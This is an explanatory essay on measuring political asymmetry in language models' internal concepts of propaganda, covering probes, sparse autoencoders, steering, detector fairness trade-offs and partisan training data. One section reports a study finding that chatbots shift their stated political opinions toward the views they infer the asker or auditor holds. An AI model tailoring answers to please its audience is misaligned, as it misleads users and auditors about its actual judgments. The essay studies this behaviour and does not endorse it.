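# Are language models' internal concepts of propaganda and manipulation politically asymmetric?

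## What it means for a model to have a concept of propaganda

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such models run chatbots, and companies also use them, or classifiers built on them, to help decide which online posts count as propaganda, manipulation or falsehood. Whether they treat political sides evenly is a question about both their answers and the internal processing that produces them.

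Suppose one post reads "Let more immigrants in and your children won't be safe on their own street", and another reads "Let the billionaires keep it all and your children won't have a home to go to". Both use the same scare tactic, a threat to the reader's children with no evidence behind it. The first uses it against immigrants, a favourite target of the American right, and the second against billionaires, a favourite target of the American left. If the posts are equally manipulative but a model registers the tactic more strongly in one of them, that is a political asymmetry. This pair is an imperfect match, since immigrants and billionaires differ in more than who dislikes them. Good matched pairs are hard to write because the two texts must share the same technique, tone and accuracy and differ only in political side. Most of the relevant studies use American texts, so "left" and "right"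 mean the American left and right unless another country is named.

### Finding a concept in the activations

A model processes a post in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation, for each word or piece of a word. Here *h* is the activation at some middle layer on the last word of the immigrant post. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions, which are lines through the space of possible activations along which the property varies. No single number in *h* stands for "scare tactic". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, treats the link between properties and directions as a hypothesis about neural networks in general, and most methods for looking inside models rely on it.

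The simplest of these methods is the probe. Collect several hundred posts that use scare tactics and several hundred that don't, run them through the model, save the activations and fit a linear classifier to them. The result is a direction *w* and a constant *b*, and the score of any new post is

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high score means "scare tactic". When the immigrant post and the billionaire post go through the same probe, *b* cancels, and the gap between their scores is *w*·(*h*₁ − *h*₂), with *h*₁ for the immigrant post and *h*₂ for the billionaire post.

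There is more than one reasonable choice of *w*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare a family of choices. One end of the family is the mean difference, which is the average activation of posts with the property minus the average of posts without it. The other end is a corrected mean difference that gives less weight to dimensions on which posts in the same class vary widely.

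Two researchers with the same model and data could report asymmetries of different sizes if one uses the mean difference and the other uses the corrected direction. Suppose scare tactics shift activations along a direction *v*, political side shifts them along a direction *p*, and *v* and *p* are not at right angles. Then a probe along the mean difference gives our two posts scores that differ in proportion to *v*·*p*, even if each class in its training data had equal numbers of left and right posts. The corrected direction treats political side as another source of spread, which shrinks the gap.

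A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form simple enough for later layers to use, but not that they do use it. The philosopher Yetman (2025) adds in *Representation in large language models* that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe may succeed on the same activations.

A worse problem is that a probe can track something that only correlates with the property. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from an early LLaMA model to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 72 to 97 per cent accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, for some probes to below chance. They had probably found a correlate of truth in the training sentences rather than truth itself. Yetman doesn't see this as much of a problem, because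 the activations still carry information about truth, if only indirectly. That is a fair reply when the question is whether models represent anything at all, but it doesn't help when the question is political asymmetry. If most of the scare tactics in the training examples came from one party's supporters, the probe could be tracking the party instead.

A probe can only find a property that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary:

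*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is, with almost all features at zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of *h* and penalises feature activity, so that the dictionary represents each text with few features. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on each word or word piece. For the immigrant post, one might hope to find that a feature for immigration and a feature for threats to children are both active.

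A person or another model names a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was labelled "influence / manipulation". Its top examples include a question about staying on the boss's radar and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and neither is close to propaganda. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and rate a label based only on selected examples like these as weak evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, which are texts that resemble real examples of the concept but should not activate the feature. For a scare-tactic feature, a calm post about immigration would be a hard negative.

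They also warn that a model may still represent information when the feature for it is inactive, because a specialised feature can activate in place of a broader one. This could easily produce a false asymmetry. For example, a general scare-tactic feature might not activate on the immigrant post because a narrower feature for anti-immigrant alarm activates instead. Someone who measured only the general feature would conclude that the model responds more to the billionaire post.

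### From presence to use

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along that direction and watching the output. In steering, they add the direction to the activation while the model runs, *h*′ = *h* + *aw*, where *a* sets the strength. If the model had classified the billionaire post as harmless and adding the scare-tactic direction makes it classify the post as propaganda, the direction can change the verdict. In ablation, they remove the direction from the activation, *h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, where *w* has length one. If the model had labeled the immigrant post propaganda and no longer does after ablation, the verdict depended on the direction.

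Researchers can run the same experiments with SAE features. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural activity, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

How active a feature is can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ranked features by activity and, separately, by how much ablating each one changed the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were also among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious step toward the answer, ranked 97th in activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but one clear case is enough to show that we can't simply infer a feature's use from its activity.

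The best direction for detecting a property is also not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. So if a probe showed a political gap along its direction but steering along that direction did very little, the two results would not contradict each other.

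Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, so the result did not show how the model normally reaches that answer. The opposite error can occur when two pathways carry the same information, because ablating one changes nothing even though the model was using it.

Yetman's test combines both kinds of evidence. Under this test, an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can use that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary a little, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether such states are concepts in the full human sense. In a more modest sense, a model can be said to have a concept of propaganda if one of its internal states meets these four conditions for propaganda.

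### What counts as propaganda

All of this requires someone to decide beforehand which texts are propaganda, and definitions differ. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024), following Jowett and O'Donnell, defines propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" for the propagandist's ends. Whether a text meets this definition depends partly on its author's intent, which the text may not reveal.

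In *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov (2019) avoid this problem by having annotators mark propaganda techniques, which are rhetorical devices that one can spot in the text without looking anything up. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had published seven such devices in 1939, in a book on the speeches of Father Coughlin. The 2019 list has 18 techniques, including name-calling and whataboutism, which charges an opponent with hypocrisy instead of answering the argument. Both of our posts use "appeal to fear/prejudice", which seeks support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative.

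Annotators can work with such a list, but the resulting labels cover more than propaganda. A sentence is labeled propaganda if it contains a single marked fragment, and slogans, repetition and flag-waving all count, so sentences in plenty of honest campaign speeches would qualify. A model that learns from these labels acquires a concept of certain kinds of rhetoric, which may or may not serve propaganda.

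Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's reasoning, though philosophers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts the main accounts by whether they emphasize bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Its standard examples include changing someone's mind about an option by making them more afraid of it. But graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body also use fear, and they are not obviously manipulative. An emotional appeal is therefore not enough to make a text manipulative, and a detector that responds to emotional intensity will wrongly flag some texts.

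The European Commission defines both misinformation and disinformation as false or misleading content and distinguishes them by intent. People spread disinformation to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, whereas they share misinformation without harmful intent. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation from one account and misinformation from another. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network that studies disinformation, warns in *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) that telling the two apart is in many cases difficult if not impossible. A model that receives only the text cannot tell them apart, because identical text produces identical activations.

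Propaganda can be true, and fact-checking each sentence would catch little propaganda of this kind. Hyska (2021), in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, discusses the philosopher Jason Stanley's example of an Islamophobic politician who announces that there are Muslims among us. The statement is accurate, and it frightens only an audience that already believes something false about Muslims. Hyska's own example doesn't depend on a false belief. A company facing a union drive hands out pamphlets about similar workplaces where organising led to outsourcing and lost jobs. Every story in them may be true, and a worker who takes them into account is not being irrational, but Hyska still counts the pamphlets as propaganda because they work to stop a group from forming. Quaranto and Stanley, in *Propaganda*, give an older case, an 1896 work of scientific racism full of statistics. The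 Council of Europe has a separate word, mal-information, for genuine information that people share to cause harm.

People can also spread falsehoods without manipulating anyone. Someone who repeats a false story about immigrant crime, believing it is true and a good reason for concern, spreads misinformation. On most accounts that person is not being manipulative, because manipulation requires intent, or at least giving reasons the speaker knows are bad. Some philosophers instead consider whether the reasons are in fact bad, which makes the distinction less clear. A probe trained on false statements and a probe trained on manipulative ones are therefore trained to detect different properties, and an asymmetry in one does not imply an asymmetry in the other.

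### Opinions, concepts and verdicts

People often confuse three questions about political bias. One is whether a model holds left-leaning opinions, in the sense that it gives left-leaning answers to questions about taxes or abortion. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) studies this question. Probes on single components of LLaMA-3.1-8B detected political leaning with up to 90 per cent accuracy, and steering moved the model's answers to a political questionnaire towards the liberal or the conservative side, in English and four other languages. These results concern the model's own politics, so we can't tell from them how it would treat our two posts.

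A separate question is whether the internal concept responds unevenly, so that the immigrant post scores higher or lower than the billionaire post on a scare-tactic direction. The remaining question is whether the final verdicts are uneven, for instance whether the model flags harmless posts from one side more often.

Any of these can hold without the others. A model may answer every questionnaire like a Democrat while its scare-tactic direction lies at right angles to the direction that separates left from right. A model with no detectable opinions may respond unevenly because its training examples were lopsided. If a classifier flags every post scoring above 1, and the immigrant post scores 3 and the billionaire post 2, it flags both even though the concept is uneven. If both posts score 2 and the threshold is 2.5, the scores alone flag neither, but an extra rule against attacks on immigrants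 in the classifier's instructions can still flag the immigrant post, making the verdicts uneven even though the concept is even.

A classifier's verdicts alone cannot show how it reached them. Yetman illustrates the general problem with Maha, a driver who picks up her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to work, and her arrival is consistent with all three. Similarly, a classifier that flags only the immigrant post may have an uneven concept of scare tactics, or an even concept and an added rule. Ablating the scare-tactic direction could help distinguish the two, because the flag should tend to disappear if it depended on the concept and stay if it came from the rule.

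## How to tell a skewed detector from a real difference between the sides

Suppose a platform's propaganda detector flags far more posts from the right than from the left over a month. The detector may be skewed, the right may have posted more propaganda, or both. We can't tell which from the number of flags, or from several other statistics that people quote in arguments over moderation.

### Four measures and an invented example

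Call the two sides A and B. On each side, let *TP* be the number of propaganda posts that the detector flags and *FN* the number that it misses. Let *FP* be the number of harmless posts that it flags by mistake and *TN* the number that it leaves alone. These counts give four rates:

- flag rate = (*TP* + *FP*) / all posts
- false-positive rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*), the share of harmless posts that receive a flag
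- false-negative rate = *FN* / (*FN* + *TP*), the share of propaganda that gets through
- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of flags that are right

For each rate, the gap is B's figure minus A's.

Each side has 1,000 posts. The base rate, the share of posts that are propaganda, is 10 per cent on side A and 20 per cent on side B. On both sides, the detector catches 80 per cent of the propaganda and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other posts (the false-positive rate). In the last column of the table, the false-positive rate on side B doubles to 10 per cent and everything else stays the same.

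| | Side A | Side B | Side B, doubled false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda posts | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Propaganda flagged | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 40 | 80 |
| All flags | 125 | 200 | 240 |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 20% | 24% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 64% | 80% | 67% |

When error rates are equal, a propaganda post has the same chance of being flagged whichever side it comes from, and so does a harmless one. B can still complain that it received 200 flags to A's 125, and A that 36 per cent of its flags are wrong, against 20 per cent of B's. B gets more flags because it has twice as much propaganda, so even a perfect detector would flag twice as many posts on side B. A's flags are wrong more often only because A has more harmless posts to flag by mistake and less propaganda to catch.

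After the doubling, the detector is skewed against B, since it is twice as likely to flag a harmless post from B as one from A. But the gap in precision shrinks from 16 points to less than 3, so a platform that checked only flagged posts would conclude that its detector had become more even.

The gaps between the two sides' false-positive and false-negative rates come closest to measuring political asymmetry, because they compare one side's harmless posts with the other side's harmless posts, and do the same for propaganda. They also take more work to measure, since someone has to check a sample of the posts that the detector did not flag.

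### Why the measures can't all be equal

A detector usually can't be even on all of these measures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why, using COMPAS, a score used to estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups.

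If *p* is the base rate in a group, then

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

A detector's false-positive rate follows by definition from its precision, its false-negative rate and the base rate *p*, which is the share of posts that are propaganda. The detector correctly flags *p* × (1 − false-negative rate) of all posts. Multiplying that by (1 − precision)/precision gives the share of all posts flagged by mistake, and dividing by 1 − *p* converts it to a share of the harmless posts. If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Base rates differed in the COMPAS data, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended.

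In the invented example, suppose we want B's precision to match A's 64 per cent while the detector still catches 80 per cent of B's propaganda. The equation gives B a false-positive rate of 0.25 × 0.5625 × 0.8, or 11.25 per cent, so the detector flags 90 harmless posts instead of 40. We could instead hold B's false-positive rate at 5 per cent and let the detector catch only 71 of B's 200 propaganda posts. Either change makes precision equal, but an error rate then differs between the sides. A detector that never flags a harmless post avoids this trade-off, because its false-positive rate is zero at any base rate.

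Many detectors give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for these detectors, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that on each side, about 30 per cent of the posts scoring 0.3 are propaganda, and likewise for other scores. The second is that harmless posts have the same average score on both sides, and the third is that propaganda posts do too. All three can hold together only if detection is perfect or propaganda is equally common on both sides.

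A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of harmless posts and *y* the average score of propaganda posts, the same for A and B. Calibration makes the average score of all posts on a side equal to its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

and therefore, unless *y* is 1, *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left-hand side is the same number for both sides, but the right-hand side is 1/9 for A and 1/4 for B. The only way out is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect detection. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much: Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score which nearly meets all three must be nearly perfect or have nearly equal base rates to work with.

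So when base rates differ, a critic of any realistic detector can find some measure on which it looks biased.

### Evidence that the base rates differ

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

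The researchers also looked at which news sites these users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and by their ratings the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group. Since fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from 970 ordinary people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By these ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user still shared four times as many low-quality links as the median Biden-hashtag user, and the Trump group still shared far more when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The New York Post and the Daily Mail scored relatively well, as did The New York Times, while sites such as Before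 It's News came at the bottom, so the raters weren't simply marking down conservative outlets.

A politically neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group. The study does not show that Twitter applied such a rule, because the researchers did not know why each account was suspended, and they say that their analysis does not rule out bias. A response in Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* attributes any heavier moderation of conservatives "largely" to their behaviour. This study cannot support that claim, because bias may still have caused part of the gap even if a neutral rule could have produced it. The sample was limited to politically active users in one election season, though the researchers found similar differences in seven other datasets, with data from 16 countries.

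The direction of the difference may depend on what is measured. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million users shared messages by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. The classifier could be skewed, so this is weaker evidence of a real difference than balanced human ratings would be.

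None of these studies measured propaganda techniques. The closest evidence on rhetoric comes from American television. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 408,464 news episodes from January 2013 to March 2025, split into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o labelled a subset for features such as criticism of one party's views or support for the other's, and a smaller model trained on those labels labelled the rest.

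| Share of segments | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the favoured party's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Criticise the opposing party's views | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Use inflammatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |

Fox supported its own side more often than it attacked the other, while MSNBC and CNN did the reverse. Fox supported its own side about 1.8 times as often as MSNBC did, but attacked the other side only about 1.2 times as often. A detector that responds mainly to support for one's own side would therefore show a much bigger difference between Fox and MSNBC than one that responds mainly to attacks, even if neither detector responded to party.

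Three research assistants checked the labels on 250 segments, and GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Four other models with different political reputations, including xAI's Grok, reproduced the main findings. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o. A skew shared by all the raters would be harder to detect. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants might share GPT's reported liberal lean.

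Differences in rhetoric can also produce a gap in false positives, even if the detector doesn't respond to party. Suppose that on every channel, a detector wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless segments with inflammatory language and 2 per cent of those without it. If inflammatory language is as common in harmless segments as in segments overall, the false-positive rate is about 8 per cent for Fox and 5 per cent for MSNBC. Fox could fairly object that angry language isn't propaganda, but the remedy would be to make the detector less sensitive to anger on every channel, not to remove a response to party.

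### When the labels are in dispute

All of these measures except the flag rate require someone to know which posts really are propaganda or false. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that misinformation researchers have no reliable way to determine this. If so, a finding that conservatives believe more misinformation might mean only that they believe more things that researchers object to. Using fact-checkers doesn't solve this, because someone must decide which ones to trust, fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and experts who agree may share a bias.

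In another invented case, 10 per cent of the posts on each side are propaganda, but annotators who dislike side B also label 90 of its 900 harmless posts as propaganda. A detector that reproduces their labels exactly will appear to make no errors on either side. It will flag 19 per cent of side B's posts and 10 per cent of the other side's, which will look like a real difference in behaviour, even though 90 of its 190 flags on side B are wrong.

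The main reply is that people who disagree politically often agree about what is unreliable. The Republican-only ratings are one piece of evidence for this. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* cites an extremely high correlation between politically balanced lay ratings of news sites and those of professional fact-checkers. But these ratings are of whole sites, while detectors usually judge individual posts, and people who agree that a site is untrustworthy can still disagree about a particular post.

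On X, users can propose corrective notes on posts through Community Notes, and a note becomes public only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 proposed notes. Posts by Republicans drew 60 per cent of the proposals but 70 per cent of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 2.3 times as many as posts by Democrats. If the difference came from Democrats unfairly targeting Republicans, requiring agreement across political lines should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. Republicans didn't draw more notes simply by posting more, since Democrats had written the larger share of a random sample of English-language posts.

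Community Notes may still not be a perfectly neutral standard. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 98,685 posts for which users had requested a note. Among posts that GPT-4.1 estimated to be equally misleading, those from right-leaning accounts had 11.4 per cent higher odds of receiving one, so note writers may respond slightly to an author's politics. But GPT-4.1 agreed with a panel of students on only 80 per cent of 200 test posts, so posts the study treats as equally misleading may still differ in accuracy. The study also counted any note that was written, whether or not raters later judged it helpful. An effect of this size would explain little of a 2.3-fold difference.

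Together, these findings are good evidence that American conservatives on Twitter shared more unreliable news and more misleading posts in the periods studied. The raters judged trustworthiness and accuracy, so the findings aren't evidence that conservatives used more scare tactics.

### Matched pairs and party-label swaps

Matched pairs avoid the base-rate problem because every left-leaning text in the test has a right-leaning partner, which gives the two sides equal base rates. If *s* is the detector's score, the asymmetry is the average of *s*(left text) − *s*(right text) over all pairs. This works for a probe on activations as well as for a finished classifier.

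The difficulty is the matching. With the immigrant post and the billionaire post, a gap could come from the scare tactic or from the subject. Adding a calm post on each subject helps to separate the two. Suppose the immigrant post scores 3 and the billionaire post 2. If the calm posts score 1.5 and 0.5, the same one-point gap exists without any scare tactic, so the detector responds to the subject. If both calm posts score 0.5, the gap appears only when the tactic does. The quantity to compare is how much the tactic raises the score on each side:

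[*s*(immigrant, scare) − *s*(immigrant, calm)] − [*s*(billionaire, scare) − *s*(billionaire, calm)]

This is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A gap already present in the calm posts still matters, because it puts harmless posts on one subject closer to the flagging threshold.

Researchers can also have a model write the texts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model answers the same request about a topic twice, once under left-wing and once under right-wing instructions. A judge model then checks whether either answer refused or pushed back against its instructions, and rates from 1 to 5 how easy the two are to tell apart. Pairs that fail these checks are removed. None of the checks compares how strongly the two answers are slanted, so a mildly slanted left-wing answer and a heavily slanted right-wing one could pass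 together. A test for political asymmetry would need an extra check, such as asking raters from both parties how manipulative each text is.

Another test is to swap the party label and keep the rest of the wording, so that "Democrats are lying to you about your taxes" becomes "Republicans are lying to you about your taxes". But the swap can also change whether a claim is true. "Democrats want to ban assault weapons" describes a position that many Democrats hold, while the swapped version is mostly false and might even read as satire. A detector of falsehood should score the two differently. The swapped sentence may also be much rarer in the model's training text, and a model can respond to unfamiliar wording regardless of party. In longer texts, other words often still indicate the original side after the swap.

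Even when two posts match in everything but their political side, scoring them equally can conflict with calibration. If propaganda is defined by intent, and ambiguous posts of a certain kind come from organised campaigns more often on side B than on side A, a calibrated detector will score B's version higher than A's. Giving both versions the same score would make the probabilities slightly less accurate.

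### Who the model takes the tester to be

The questions used to test a chatbot may suggest who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much this affects the political opinions that models express. In April 2026 they put questions from three standard instruments to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. The questions included 1,540 from Pew Research surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They then repeated the 500 most partisan of these, along with the other two instruments, changing only a short introduction in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

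When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions, depending on the model. When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, a drop of 28 to 62 points. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent. Measured by the average distance between the models' answers and each party's, the shift to the right was 8.0 times the shift to the left. Part of this difference arises because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

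Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat the ordinary test question as coming from someone who wants a left-leaning answer. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker hoped to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time when the question had no introduction, 87 per cent with a progressive introduction and 19 per cent with a conservative one. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, they described a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time.

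Törnberg and Schimmel accept that part of the shift probably comes from models treating "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to give a conservative answer. They also could not find a neutral baseline. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers slightly to the right, which could mean that these people sound a little conservative or that the usual question leans slightly left. One of their instruments, the Political Compass Test, has 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score as more right-wing than it is. Matched pairs avoid that problem because each side has the same number of texts.

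These were questions about opinions, and verdicts on propaganda may shift less, or not at all. But a matched-pair test that uses one fixed question measures the gap for only one implied asker. Suppose a chatbot rates the immigrant post as more manipulative than the billionaire post when the question sounds academic. If the gap disappears when a conservative asks, the model was partly adjusting to its audience. Probes have the same problem, because the activations on a post also depend on the text before it. The remedy is to run every pair under several introductions, including a conservative and a progressive one, and report the gap for each.

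## How training text, labels and alignment could tilt the concept

Suppose a matched-pair test finds that a model scores the immigrant post higher than the billionaire post for the same scare tactic. The gap could come from pretraining, alignment or the labelled texts used to train a probe or detector. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model from text that comes mostly from the web. Developers then align that model by training it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. If the gap comes from pretraining, it should already appear in the base model. If it comes from the labels, it should shrink when researchers train the same probe on a different labelled collection.

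### Political content in the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the published training data of three model families and used two other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages used to train Falcon2-11B, 3.13 per cent of documents leaned left and 1.38 per cent leaned right. Four pretraining collections had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The true ratio may be higher, because in a test on hand-labelled news articles, the sorting models missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones.

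In a second estimate, politically slanted documents from left-leaning news outlets made up 1.34 per cent of RefinedWeb and those from right-leaning outlets 0.22 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. The estimate used a list of the 94 most-visited American news sites of 2019, which counts an outlet as left-leaning if annotators rated more of its articles left than right, however many they rated neutral. The list has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the ratio per outlet is only about 1.6 to one. In Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered collection, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 per cent of the matched documents and make up 79 per cent of the list, so there is almost no difference per outlet.

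The per-outlet figures don't remove the imbalance, because a model learns from the total amount of text. But they show that the size of the imbalance depends heavily on which outlets are on the list, and this list leaves out thousands of smaller sites.

A model learns the word "propaganda" largely from the sentences that contain it, so the effect of extra left-leaning text depends on whose messages those sentences describe. RefinedWeb has 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. If both kinds call the other side's messages propaganda equally often, 69 per cent of these accusations are against the right. If right-leaning documents do so 2.27 times as often, the accusations balance. Ceron and colleagues did not count them, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. Neutral documents, which make up over 95 per cent of RefinedWeb, also teach a model what propaganda is,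 as a history of wartime posters would.

The imbalance could also have the opposite effect, because a model trained on more left-wing argument might represent left-wing techniques in finer detail and so detect them better.

### An experiment with partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training a language model on partisan text changes a detector later built on it. The researchers mainly used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They gave different copies extra pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums, from which they had tried to remove hateful content. They then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation, with the same settings, so consistent differences between the copies must come from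 the partisan text.

The extra text changed the opinions the models expressed. On the social scale of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller, and more text or longer training did not produce extreme scores.

The hate-speech detectors differed by a few points at most. Their scores out of 100 depended on the group under attack:

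| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The copies trained on left-leaning text did better on hate speech against minorities. Feng and colleagues also report that the copies trained on right-leaning text did better on hate speech against dominant groups, but this pattern is less consistent. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the best of the four on hate speech against white people and the worst on hate speech against men. All four copies, including the two trained on right-leaning text, did worse on hate speech against white people than against black people.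 This gap must come from something the copies share, such as the hate-speech examples, or from posts about white people being harder to classify.

The misinformation examples came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Copies trained on left-leaning text were better at catching misinformation from right-leaning media and worse at catching it from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times. Copies trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. One test item, labelled fake, quoted Bernie Sanders saying that people in Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. Both left-leaning copies accepted it and both right-leaning copies rejected it. The verdicts were reversed for an item about Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels.

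When true and false items count equally, the left-leaning copies were slightly more accurate overall, scoring 88.6 and 87.8 per cent against 86.5 and 86.0 for the right-leaning copies. RoBERTa without any partisan text scored 88.8.

So partisan text alone can tilt a detector, and it seems to make a model less likely to flag text from the side it has seen more of. This is evidence against the idea that more exposure to left-wing argument makes a model better at detecting left-wing manipulation. If the same holds for large models, a left-heavy training collection would make them somewhat more likely to flag falsehoods from the right. But Feng and colleagues trained each copy on a concentrated set of text from one side, whereas a modern model learns from both sides and from far more neutral text. Their scores also combine missed falsehoods with false alarms, so a copy that did well on Fox News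 may have caught more falsehoods or wrongly flagged fewer true items. They did not examine activations or test propaganda techniques.

### Which outlets supply the propaganda

Many early propaganda datasets labelled articles by outlet. If a news-rating source such as the website Media Bias/Fact Check classed an outlet as propagandistic, all its articles were labelled propaganda. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) warns that this introduces noise, because propagandistic outlets also publish ordinary reports and respected ones sometimes publish slanted articles.

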